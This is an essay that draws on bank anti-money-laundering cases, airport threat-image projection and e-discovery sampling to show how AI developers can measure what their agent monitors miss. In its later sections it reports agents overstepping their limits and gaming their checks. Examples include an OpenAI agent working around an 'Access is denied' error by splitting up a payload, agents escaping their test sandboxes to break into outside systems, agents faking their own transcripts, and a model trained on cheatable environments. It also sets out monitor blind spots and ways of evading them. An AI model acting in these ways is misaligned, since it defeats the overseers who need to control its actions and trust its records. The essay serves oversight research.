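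Between 2009 and 2014, the bank let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, but left these transfers out of its automated monitoring system. Branch staff who noticed something odd filled in referral forms, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate those forms until June 2013. When the bank reviewed six months of Western Union transfers, it filed 431 late reports.

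FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, though payments to other authorities could count towards much of that. The OCC fined it $75 million, and its parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges, admitting that it had willfully failed to maintain an effective programme. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and internal memos had warned of the staff shortage.

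### The earlier Wachovia case

U.S. Bank's managers could have learned from Wachovia, which FinCEN had penalised eight years earlier. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) describes how Wachovia made more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks. Wachovia repeatedly adjusted the system monitoring these transfers so that it raised about 300 alerts a month, the number its staff could handle. In some months the system raised as few as 80. A more general system also monitored the foreign banks' accounts, but it raised no alerts on most of them during the year that investigators examined.

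The few alerts still took a lot of work to review, because each contained an average of 1,400 transactions, and some contained 30,000. At that average, 300 alerts would have contained about 420,000 transactions, only 7% of the monthly total. A team with few alerts can therefore look idle when it has far more to read than it can manage. The same could happen to teams monitoring AI agents, because one alert might refer to a single command or to a trajectory that takes over an hour to read.

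After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of alerts began to fluctuate and sometimes exceeded 500. When the number of alerts stays flat from month to month, staffing may therefore have been determining the threshold.

FinCEN's $110 million penalty against Wachovia was its largest against a financial institution up to that point, according to *Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank* (2010). Wachovia neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings. In its *Consent Order* (2010), the OCC blamed the bank for "placing too much emphasis on staffing considerations" when it set its alerts. By the time of the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told the industry that it considered such alert caps reckless.

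### Whether a fixed review budget repeats the error

An AI developer whose staff read the 500 most suspicious trajectories each week is doing much the same thing U.S. Bank did with its scoring tool. Pramod and colleagues also fix the review budget when they compare monitors. This makes sense in an experiment, because otherwise a monitor could score better just by giving people more to read. But it isn't a reason for a developer to keep its budget fixed as its agents do more work.

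Suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 runs a week, of which 25 are harmful. People read the 500 runs that the monitor ranks highest, and these include 20 of the harmful ones. The following year, the agents complete 200,000 runs a week, of which 50 are harmful. People still read the top 500, which now include 30 harmful runs. Alert precision has risen from 4% to 6%, so the reviewers' work seems more productive. But the monitor's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, and the number of harmful runs that nobody reads has risen from five a week to 20.

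The developer could reply that nobody can review everything and that every threshold leaves something out, and regulators accept this. FinCEN's deputy director said in *Prepared Remarks of Peter Alvarado* that the agency does not expect banks to meet an "unnecessary and arbitrarily high standard". The OCC didn't require Wachovia to investigate every unusual payment, but it ruled out monitoring settings based on staffing constraints. It told the bank to base the settings on a thorough, documented analysis of risk, to have someone independent review them periodically, and to keep checking whether it had enough staff.

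This standard seems right to me for banks, and it suits AI developers too. Developers can defend a limit on review if they have measured what reviewers miss because of it and can explain why those misses are acceptable.

For about five years, U.S. Bank measured what its monitoring missed and did nothing about it, so measurement alone is not enough. A developer could decide in advance what result would force a change. For example, it might commit to hiring reviewers or running fewer agents if more than one in 20 of the runs it samples from just below the alert threshold are harmful.

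If a bank lifts a cap on alerts without hiring anyone, its reviewers may miss the misconduct that the cap would have hidden. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, quotes a FinCEN order about another bank, where analysts were reviewing an average of 100 alerts a day. If that means 100 each, they had less than five minutes per alert. The officer in charge responded by cutting the number of alerts without enough risk-based justification, and FinCEN also objected to that. A fixed team may well catch more by reviewing the top 500 alerts carefully than by skimming 2,000. U.S. Bank's central error was keeping its team so small after its own sampling had shown how much it was missing.

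### Real alerts that people closed

Some firms raise the right alert and then dismiss it. The FCA found firms that escalated insider-dealing alerts only when the reviewer saw an obvious link between the client and either the company or the source of the information. Such a link makes a trade more suspicious, but its absence doesn't clear the client. Someone who hears about a merger from a friend of a friend may have no visible connection to either company.

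Other firms told their analysts to look for signs of market abuse without explaining what the signs were or what information to check. The FCA saw cases where analysts at these firms relied on too little information, or the wrong information, and closed alerts they should have escalated.

The clearest numbers come from Wachovia, where one unit cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions in 2008. Banks must file a routine report on any cash transaction above $10,000, and the unit closed the alerts once the bank had filed that report, without asking whether the activity was also suspicious. A later check of 100 of the alerts found that the unit should have referred 85 for further review because they showed signs of suspicious activity. FinCEN concluded that Wachovia prioritized clearing alerts over finding suspicious activity.

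In trade surveillance, the closest case is JPMorgan's 2020 spoofing settlement, which cost the bank a record $920 million and covered misconduct between 2008 and 2016. The CFTC found that the bank had failed to identify, adequately investigate and stop the spoofing despite numerous red flags, including alerts from its own surveillance. So the surveillance had caught at least some of the spoofing. But the bank had also received allegations from one of its own traders and inquiries from the CFTC and the exchange operator CME. Such inquiries are far rarer than surveillance alerts, so alert fatigue is a poor explanation for ignoring them.

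All these cases involve trades, orders or cash. It is hard to find a public enforcement case in which a reviewer opened an incriminating chat and wrongly closed the alert, even though banks have people read huge numbers of chats.

### How much alert fatigue explains

Alert fatigue can't directly explain the failures at Firms A, B and C, at Citigroup, or on JPMorgan's unmonitored venues, because reviewers had no alert to dismiss. It may have contributed indirectly if staff were too busy with false alerts to test the data feeds, but the regulators cited other causes, such as untested assumptions, coding mistakes and confusion over who was responsible.

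The workload at U.S. Bank and Wachovia led managers to restrict what investigators saw. U.S. Bank's late reports concerned activity that investigators had never reviewed. More investigators and lower thresholds could have helped the bank catch that activity in time, but better breaks or more varied shifts would not have.

A firm's procedures are often a simpler explanation than fatigue, even for the wrongly closed alerts. If a firm requires an obvious link to the company, a reviewer will close an alert that lacks one, whether rested or tired. The 85% error rate in Wachovia's sample also looks more like the result of a bad procedure than of occasional lapses in attention. Tired reviewers who were still trying to judge each alert would probably have got more of them right.

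Fatigue could still be common, because it is harder to detect than a missing data feed. Investigators can discover a missing feed years later by comparing the exchange's records with the bank's. But when a tired reviewer wrongly closes an alert with a plausible note, the record looks just like a correct decision. To find the mistake, someone would have to learn about the misconduct in another way, trace it back to the alert and establish that the reviewer should have escalated it. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the reviewer had been tired, rushed or badly trained. A bank could find more of these mistakes by having a second person reread a sample of closed alerts, but the FCA found that some firms that outsourced their reviews did little or no such checking.

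## Measuring what the monitor and the reviewers miss

A bank can count the alerts its monitor raised and the alerts its reviewers closed, but neither number shows how much misconduct the monitor or the reviewers missed. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, reviewers received 80 alerts, escalated six real ones and closed the other 74. The monitor missed two bad items, but if it had missed 200, reviewers would still have received 80 alerts and closed 74.

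People also overestimate how much they have found. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the ones the other side has a right to see. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a study by Blair and Maron (1985) in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and this high precision may have misled them.

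### Just below the threshold

Below-threshold sampling, which U.S. Bank used until 2012, would work for AI agents too. A developer whose monitor raises an alert at 8 out of 10 might have people read some of the runs that scored 7. Suppose 4,000 runs a week score 7, and people read 200 of them and find two harmful ones. The best estimate is 40 harmful runs a week at that score, and people would have to read about 100 runs to find each harmful one. But since they found only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 140 a week.

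Checking a threshold by sampling the items just below it takes little effort, because those items are more likely to be bad than most unflagged items. Half of U.S. Bank's samples led to reports, which made it obvious that the bank was investigating too little. But reviewers can't learn much about runs that scored 1 by sampling runs that scored 7. A monitor that doesn't recognise some kind of misconduct may give it the lowest score, and an order that never reaches the monitor gets no score at all, so JPMorgan couldn't have found its missing orders this way. Simple lexicons have no near misses to sample, because a message either contains a listed phrase or doesn't.

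### Random samples of everything unflagged

A random sample can catch what the monitor scored badly or never received, as long as the bank draws it from the original records. The difficulty is how many items people have to read. If a share *p* of the unflagged items is bad, the chance that one randomly chosen item is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

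chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this calculation to plan a different kind of check, in which independent auditors would question AI researchers about work that AI may have largely written. Developers would hold back releases that depend on work nobody can adequately explain. The first three rows below come from the paper. The last row applies the same formula to one in 12,000, the ratio of STORs to alerts in PwC's survey.

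| Share that is bad | Samples for a 50% chance of a find | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| One in 12,000 | about 8,300 | about 27,600 | about 55,300 |

If a quarter of the researchers' projects would fail an audit, 17 audits are almost certain to include a failure. But if one unflagged message in 12,000 is bad, a bank has to read about 36,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including one. That takes 2,400 hours at four minutes each. A reader who recognises only three out of four bad messages would need to read about 48,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

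A sample that contains no bad items still sets a limit on how common they can be. If a sample of *n* items would contain no bad ones only 5% of the time when their true rate is *p*, then (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly *p* = 3 ÷ *n* for small *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 1,600 of the documents that the software excluded. If none is relevant, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.19%. Their own figure is 0.23% because they use a two-sided confidence interval, which is a little more cautious.

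The bank in the A-Team study leaves about 5.49 million messages a day unflagged. If it read 1,600 of them and found nothing wrong, the limit of 0.19% would still allow about 10,000 bad messages a day.

### From a sample to a catch rate

Lawyers use a sample of the unflagged documents, which they call an elusion sample, to estimate the software's catch rate:

missed items ≈ unflagged items × finds ÷ sample size

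catch rate ≈ items found ÷ (items found + missed items)

In a lawsuit between O2COOL and Deal Genius, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 unflagged documents and found two that it should have handed over, according to a ruling published by FindLaw. Applying that rate to all the unflagged documents gives about 490 missed documents, but because the sample contained only two, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 1,800.

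Reviewers can estimate the catch rate more precisely when they have already found many cases. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional body for electronic evidence specialists, gives an example in which reviewers have found about 4,000 relevant documents. A sample of 1,078 from the discard pile contains three more, which puts the catch rate between 83% and 99%. An AI developer will usually have found far fewer harmful runs. If it has found 20 and then reads 3,000 of 99,500 unflagged runs without finding another, there could still be up to about 100 more, so its catch rate could be between 17% and 100%.

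### Reading more where the risk is higher

The developer can improve the chance of finding a harmful run by reading more of the runs in which harm is most likely. Suppose a million unflagged runs include 100 harmful ones, and 60 of these are among the 50,000 runs in which the agent had access to passwords. A random sample of 2,000 runs has an 18% chance of including at least one harmful run. If the developer instead samples 1,500 runs with password access and 500 without, the chance rises to 84%.

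To estimate the total number of harmful runs, the developer has to weight each one found. A harmful run in the password group counts as about 33, because people read one in 33 runs from that group. A harmful run among the others counts as 1,900. A single chance find there would greatly change the estimate, so the developer should treat it mainly as a reason to sample more.

Those 500 runs are worth keeping even though they will probably contain nothing, because the developer may be wrong about where the risk is and will never find out if it only reads runs with password access. Bodkin and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose some projects at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review. Grossman and Cormack recommend deliberate searches for unusual examples as well as random sampling, because the most important documents may look unlike the rest. For instance,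 a bank could search the messages of everyone who worked on a merger, whether or not the monitor flagged any.

### What airports learned from fake threats

A seeded case is a known bad example that a bank secretly places among the real items. Because the bank knows how many it planted, it can measure a catch rate even if real misconduct is extremely rare. If it plants 100 cases and reviewers catch 80, their true catch rate for cases like those is probably between 71% and 87%.

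Airports do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images, a method called threat image projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They checked reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. It took roughly 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for rough comparisons. For decisions that affect somebody's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

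The test became less informative as screeners improved. By the last six months, most scores were so high that it took 189 images to reach even 0.7. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who were better at spotting the fakes were also better at spotting the real items. But the detection rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than for the fakes. Scores on fake threats can therefore show which screeners need training, or whether a team is getting worse, but they overstate how many real threats the screeners would catch.

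Some of the fakes look wrong because they lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray or appear to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on images from an airport's own system. Items at odd angles, which appeared in about one image in six, were easier to spot, but items passing through other objects were not. The flaws had little effect overall, since without the odd angles the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

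The choice of bag mattered more. The software often put threats in nearly empty trays or simple bags, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide anything. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simple images, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

American airports had more basic problems, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nearly 14% of airports sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) no data on fake threats in 2013. Some had switched the software off for long periods because it didn't work with new X-ray machines. In October 2016, the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data, as GAO later recorded.

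The TSA also ran covert tests with local staff. When it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Smaller airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A bank that lets the surveillance team write its own seeded cases would run the same risk.

### Whether planted cases keep people alert

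Airports also use fake threats to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets, and some evidence supports this practice. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, added artificial signals to sonar displays and gave people feedback on their performance. People detected targets much faster and spent more time watching the display, though false alarms rose modestly. The improvement wasn't simply due to the larger number of signals, and a further experiment with trained sonar operators confirmed the improvement.

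By contrast, Urbach (1995), in *The Use of Artificial Signals and Peak Shift*, found that artificial signals made no difference when people judged the width of angles. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, changing how often threats appeared changed how readily screeners flagged bags, so planted threats could affect screeners in this way. Neither Buser and colleagues nor Riz à Porta and colleagues compared screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who saw none, so their studies can't show whether planted threats make screeners more alert.

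The feedback can even do harm. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the software immediately reveals whether it was fake. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who have only seen fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn the software added nothing to it. A bank could avoid this by telling the reviewer whether an escalated case was planted only after an investigator has looked at it.

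### How nine banks tested their models

A bank can also use planted examples to test its monitor. A fake chat placed directly in the review queue tests only the reviewers, but one that enters the bank's systems along with the real messages tests the data feed, the monitor and the reviewers together. Testing them together matters because their catch rates multiply. Grossman and Cormack calculate that three stages that each catch 70% of what reaches them catch only 34% overall.

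In 2023 the FCA looked at how nine investment banks tested the models they use to detect client order front running (trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price move it will cause). Most banks ran some kind of test every year and had formal procedures for it. The others had a semi-formal process or none. The tests covered the models' settings, logic and code, and whether their data were complete and accurate.

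About half the banks concentrated on the settings, checking, for example, whether a 2% price move would be a better threshold than 3%. Such checks are sensible, but they wouldn't have revealed that Firm A's news feed was off or that Firm B's code contained a mistake. Planted trades that should have raised alerts might well have revealed both problems. Firm B's test would have needed a bond the firm rarely traded, since the model worked properly for popular ones.

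The FCA published no figures on how much misconduct the nine banks' models missed, and it acknowledges that it looked at only one type of alert. It also saw that approvals at some firms took a long time because they involved so many steps. A bank that needs months to approve a test can't repeat it every time someone changes a data feed, so the FCA suggests weighing frequent light tests against occasional thorough ones.

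### Planting trajectories

Developers can make a seeded trajectory in several ways. They can insert a harmful step into a real trajectory, but the later steps may not fit. If the inserted step deletes a file at message 40 and the agent reads that file at message 50, the reviewer will know that something is wrong. Developers can also tell an agent to do something harmful on a test system and keep the whole record. The steps will be consistent, but invented company names or empty mailboxes may reveal that the trajectory was staged. Or they can reuse past incidents, which are realistic, but there are few of them and reviewers may remember them.

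Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026), similar to the test-system approach, in which developers direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether their usual oversight catches it. Bodkin and colleagues note that this mostly tests automated oversight, so a developer who wants to know how well human reviewers do has to let the case reach them.

If the airport results carry over, developers should worry less about small flaws than about making the harm too easy to find. An agent that copies a password file in a ten-message run is as easy to spot as a gun in an empty tray. A better test would put the same action at message 60 of a long debugging session, where the agent has good reasons to open many configuration files. An agent trying to avoid detection would presumably choose the long session.

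A developer can check for giveaways by asking some reviewers to sort a mix of planted and real trajectories. If they can reliably tell which are which, the planted ones need to be more realistic. The developer should also plant harmless trajectories made in the same way. Otherwise reviewers could learn to escalate anything that looks artificial, and their catch rate would rise without their getting better at spotting harm. Planting harmless trajectories also lets the developer measure how often reviewers raise false alarms, which the airport in Buser and colleagues' study couldn't measure with its fake threats.

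Seeded cases, however realistic, only cover kinds of harm that somebody thought of. A 90% catch rate on planted password thefts is no evidence of the catch rate for agents that quietly falsify test results.

### Reading closed alerts a second time

Seeded cases don't show which real alerts the reviewers wrongly closed, so somebody has to reread a sample of the closed alerts. Lawyers have found that skipping this kind of check can make a document search look far better than it was. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents, in which experts recheck a sample from each of three groups.

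| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked as relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked as irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Someone who samples only the unread documents and trusts the reviewers about the rest will estimate a catch rate of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. The three samples together give 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had seen most of the missed documents. The same gap appears in practice. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a sample of the unread documents gave a catch rate of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%. Courts in two large American cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, have refused to accept a sample drawn only from the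 unread documents.

For a bank, the equivalent formula is:

combined catch rate ≈ real cases escalated ÷ (real cases escalated + real cases closed + real cases never flagged)

The second review has to be blind. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the samples together and hiding the software's score, the earlier decision and the group each document came from, because this information sways even conscientious readers. Someone given 400 closed alerts to check can tell that the first reviewers closed them all, so the bank should mix in escalated alerts and remove the first reviewers' notes.

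Even then, the second reader isn't always right. Grossman and Cormack report that two equally qualified reviewers disagree about roughly 30% of documents. Where real cases are rare, even a low error rate can produce more wrong objections than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 closed alerts were real. A second reader who recognises 15 of them and wrongly objects to 2% of the others will raise about 215 objections, of which only 15 are correct. A third person should examine each objection before the bank concludes that its reviewers missed 215 cases.

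A second reader who follows the same bad procedure as the first will make the same mistakes. If both close every insider-dealing alert where the client has no obvious link to the company, they will agree, and the bank won't learn whether any of those alerts should have stayed open. The second reader needs more time or better evidence, such as the client's trading history.

Reviewers of an AI agent's work can disagree for two reasons, which call for different responses. One reviewer may have missed a step, say at message 60, and will change their mind once somebody points it out. The developer should count that as a miss. But two reviewers may also see the same step and disagree about whether it was harmful, for instance when an agent gets around a broken permission check to finish its task. More careful reading won't settle that, so the developer has to decide what its agents may do, write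 the rule down and apply it to both old and new cases.

Someone also has to make the final decision in disputed cases. In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, researchers can appeal a failed audit to a review board, and any restrictions stay in place while the board decides. A developer could similarly keep an agent's access limited until a panel has ruled on a disputed trajectory. The developer could also have a second team review the same sample independently, as Grossman and Cormack suggest for lawyers. If the original reviewers agree with the experts as often as the second team does, they are probably doing about as well as people can at that task.

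Until the panel rules, the developer can calculate the catch rate both ways. Suppose reviewers caught 40 clearly harmful runs, missed 10, and closed another 10 that are still in dispute. Their catch rate is 80% if the disputed runs were harmless and 67% if they were harmful.

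## How AI developers monitor their agents, and what their alert counts show

In the five months to March 2026, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity on the company's own coding agents, and none of the highest severity. Some banks raise several times as many alerts in a day. OpenAI's low total doesn't by itself show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed misbehavior.

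### How OpenAI's monitor works

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and change the company's code. The agents can reach some internal systems and read the code behind their safeguards, so in some cases they could try to alter those safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitor for these agents worked in March.

When a session ends, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews all the messages, tool calls and tool outputs, along with the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. It looks for behaviour that doesn't fit what the user wanted or that breaks OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes, it gives any suspicious session a category and a severity level and alerts staff. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team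 review the escalated cases. People see only the sessions that look problematic, which OpenAI says limits how much of its employees' work others read.

The 30 minutes is the time from the end of a session to the alert, and a person may take much longer to reach a decision. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert could arrive more than six hours later. OpenAI says faster review would make the system more useful for security, and that the system could eventually check actions before agents take them.

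In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small pieces so that no single step looked bad, then switched to an approach the rules allowed. A monitor that scored one command at a time might well have missed this. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

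### Between 10 and 50 alerts per million runs

OpenAI reported "tens of millions" of trajectories. If that means 20 to 100 million, the monitor raised 10 to 50 moderate alerts per million trajectories. The bank in the A-Team study with 7,000 alerts a day raised about 1,300 per million messages, roughly 25 to 130 times that rate.

A trajectory is also much longer than a chat message. If the average trajectory contained 50 messages, OpenAI's monitor raised at most one moderate alert per million messages. But the 1,000 alerts exclude those of lower severity, so the monitor may have flagged many more sessions.

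Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour or get it past the monitor. These sessions are much like seeded cases, but calculating a catch rate from them would also require the number of sessions that raised no alert. The total also doesn't separate real misbehaviour from false alarms, so it can't be compared with the banks' false-alert share of 90% to 99%.

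A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week. One full-time reviewer could spend more than 50 minutes on each, while a chat reviewer at a bank may have four minutes. The number of alerts alone shouldn't force reviewers to hurry, but they might still miss real cases because those cases are rare or because they distrust the monitor.

### Three ways to get the same count

A low alert count may mean the agents behave well, the threshold for an alert is high, or the monitor is weak. A hypothetical monitor could raise 1,000 alerts on 30 million runs for any of these reasons.

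| | Misbehaving runs | Real alerts | False alerts | Misbehaving runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved agents, good monitor | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Strict threshold | 10,000 | 950 | 50 | 9,050 |
| Weak monitor | 10,000 | 200 | 800 | 9,800 |

Reviewers would soon notice this weak monitor, because four in five of its alerts are false. They would have trouble telling the other two cases apart, because nearly every alert is real in both. Reviewing a sample of activity that scored below the alert threshold would distinguish them. That may not expose a monitor that recognises only one blatant kind of misbehaviour, but planting varied test cases could.

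OpenAI has some evidence that its monitor works well. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, plus others that they hadn't. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the monitor could still miss about 10% of such cases. Employees also tend to report behaviour that is easy to notice, which is probably easy for a monitor to detect too.

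The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI says the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects, and that the company can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is even harder to interpret. OpenAI designed that level for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues hidden aims. If the monitor detects half of all scheming runs, there were probably fewer than five such runs, because it would have had only a 3% chance of missing all five. If it detects one in 100, there could have been nearly 300. A bank's insider-dealing rule once raised no alerts for three years because nobody had turned on its news feed. A developer should therefore run its monitor on staged examples of scheming to check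 that the top severity level can produce alerts at all.

Changes in the count over time can mislead too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and internal use among the ways the company judges its models. If a new model triggers half as many alerts as the old one, it may behave better, or its written reasoning may reveal less. The second possibility is a real concern. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decline in how well a monitor can use the model's chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

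Developers therefore need new seeded cases for each new model. Cases from an old model show whether the monitor can still read that model's reasoning, but they reveal little about whether it can read the new model's.

### Runs outside the 99.9%

OpenAI's monitor covered at least 99.9% of internal coding traffic in March. The rest came mostly from custom or local set-ups. With tens of millions of runs, 0.1% could be 20,000 to 100,000 runs. The unmonitored runs also weren't a random sample, and unusual set-ups might be more likely to have unusual problems.

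The larger gap was in what counted as coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on those agents. OpenAI reached this conclusion after the fact, when it knew what to look for, but a day is plenty of time for a person to read an alert and stop the agents. Like JPMorgan's unmonitored exchanges, the benchmark runs couldn't trigger an alert, however good the monitor was.

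The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI control, investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful faking. The faking it found was all small in scale, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Developers therefore have to protect transcripts from tampering by the agents, as well as read them.

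METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) also found that when testing began in July, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for its strongest models, those at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

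The October system has more stages than the March one. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity rather than its words. A language model then acts as a reviewer, an AI agent investigates, and another automated investigation follows before people respond. At a bank, people would do much of that investigating.

Adding stages should reduce the number of false alarms people have to read, but each stage can also miss real cases. If each stage sees only what the previous one passed on, the catch rates multiply, so four automated stages that each kept 90% of the real cases would pass about 66% of them to a person. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. The most useful result would be the catch rate of all the stages together.

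Monitoring training runs carries a risk that banks don't face in the same form. If training penalises a model whenever the monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor while continuing the behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic say they design their monitoring to avoid encouraging this.

OpenAI can also act faster once someone orders a halt. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of the order. That speed would matter much less if the alert had sat unread for an hour.

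### Anthropic's 50 trajectories a week

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks only a sample of much of its internal traffic. According to its August 2026 risk report, one monitor covers all output with extended reasoning from common agent software, but not the prompts that led to it. Another monitor covers both prompts and output, but checks only 25% of the impactful tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

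The chance of catching harm at a 25% sampling rate depends on where the harm occurs. Suppose an agent makes ten impactful calls in a run, and Anthropic samples each call independently. The monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one. But if only the tenth call is harmful, the earlier calls won't reveal it, and the chance of catching it is at most 25%. A single harmful call in the traffic sampled at 0.2% has a one in 500 chance of being read.

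A second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for AI control researchers to read. This is close to OpenAI's 46 alerts a week, though the two companies count different things. In a 40-hour week, one person could spend 48 minutes on each of the 50, which would be enough for most short runs but not for the longest ones.

If the number stayed near 50 while Anthropic's agents did several times as much work, staffing might be limiting it, as happened at Wachovia. One week's figure can't show whether this is the case, or how many real cases the second stage discards.

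### A search for four incidents

Anthropic also searched old records much more broadly after learning that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search.

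The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January of that year.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. PwC's banks filed one report per 12,000 alerts, but their reviewers read every alert. Reading Anthropic's flagged transcripts at four minutes each would have taken a person roughly 300 years of full-time work.

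The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But with only four cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 47%. All four also came from tests that the same outside partner built, and the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

### Correct flags that people dismissed

Anthropic has published one clear example of people closing alerts they should have acted on. The alerts were about training environments, which are the simulated tasks and scoring rules that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Automated monitors flag environments that a model can cheat on, and people then decide whether each flag is right.

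Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that some reviewers dismissed flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company doesn't say how many flags these reviewers dismissed or why.

A shortage of time seems a more likely explanation than a rarity of real problems. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that staff then had to fix. A reviewer of those environments would have seen real faults fairly often.

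Dismissing such a flag could have serious consequences. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 environments with known ways to cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's released models behaved better in the same simulations. The experiment doesn't show how a few flawed environments among many good ones would affect a model, but Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to its real incidents. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise.

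### When the user is the reviewer

In some systems, the person who gave the agent its task also reviews the alerts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on its own for very long periods. The monitor follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. If the user thinks the alert is false, they can let the model continue.

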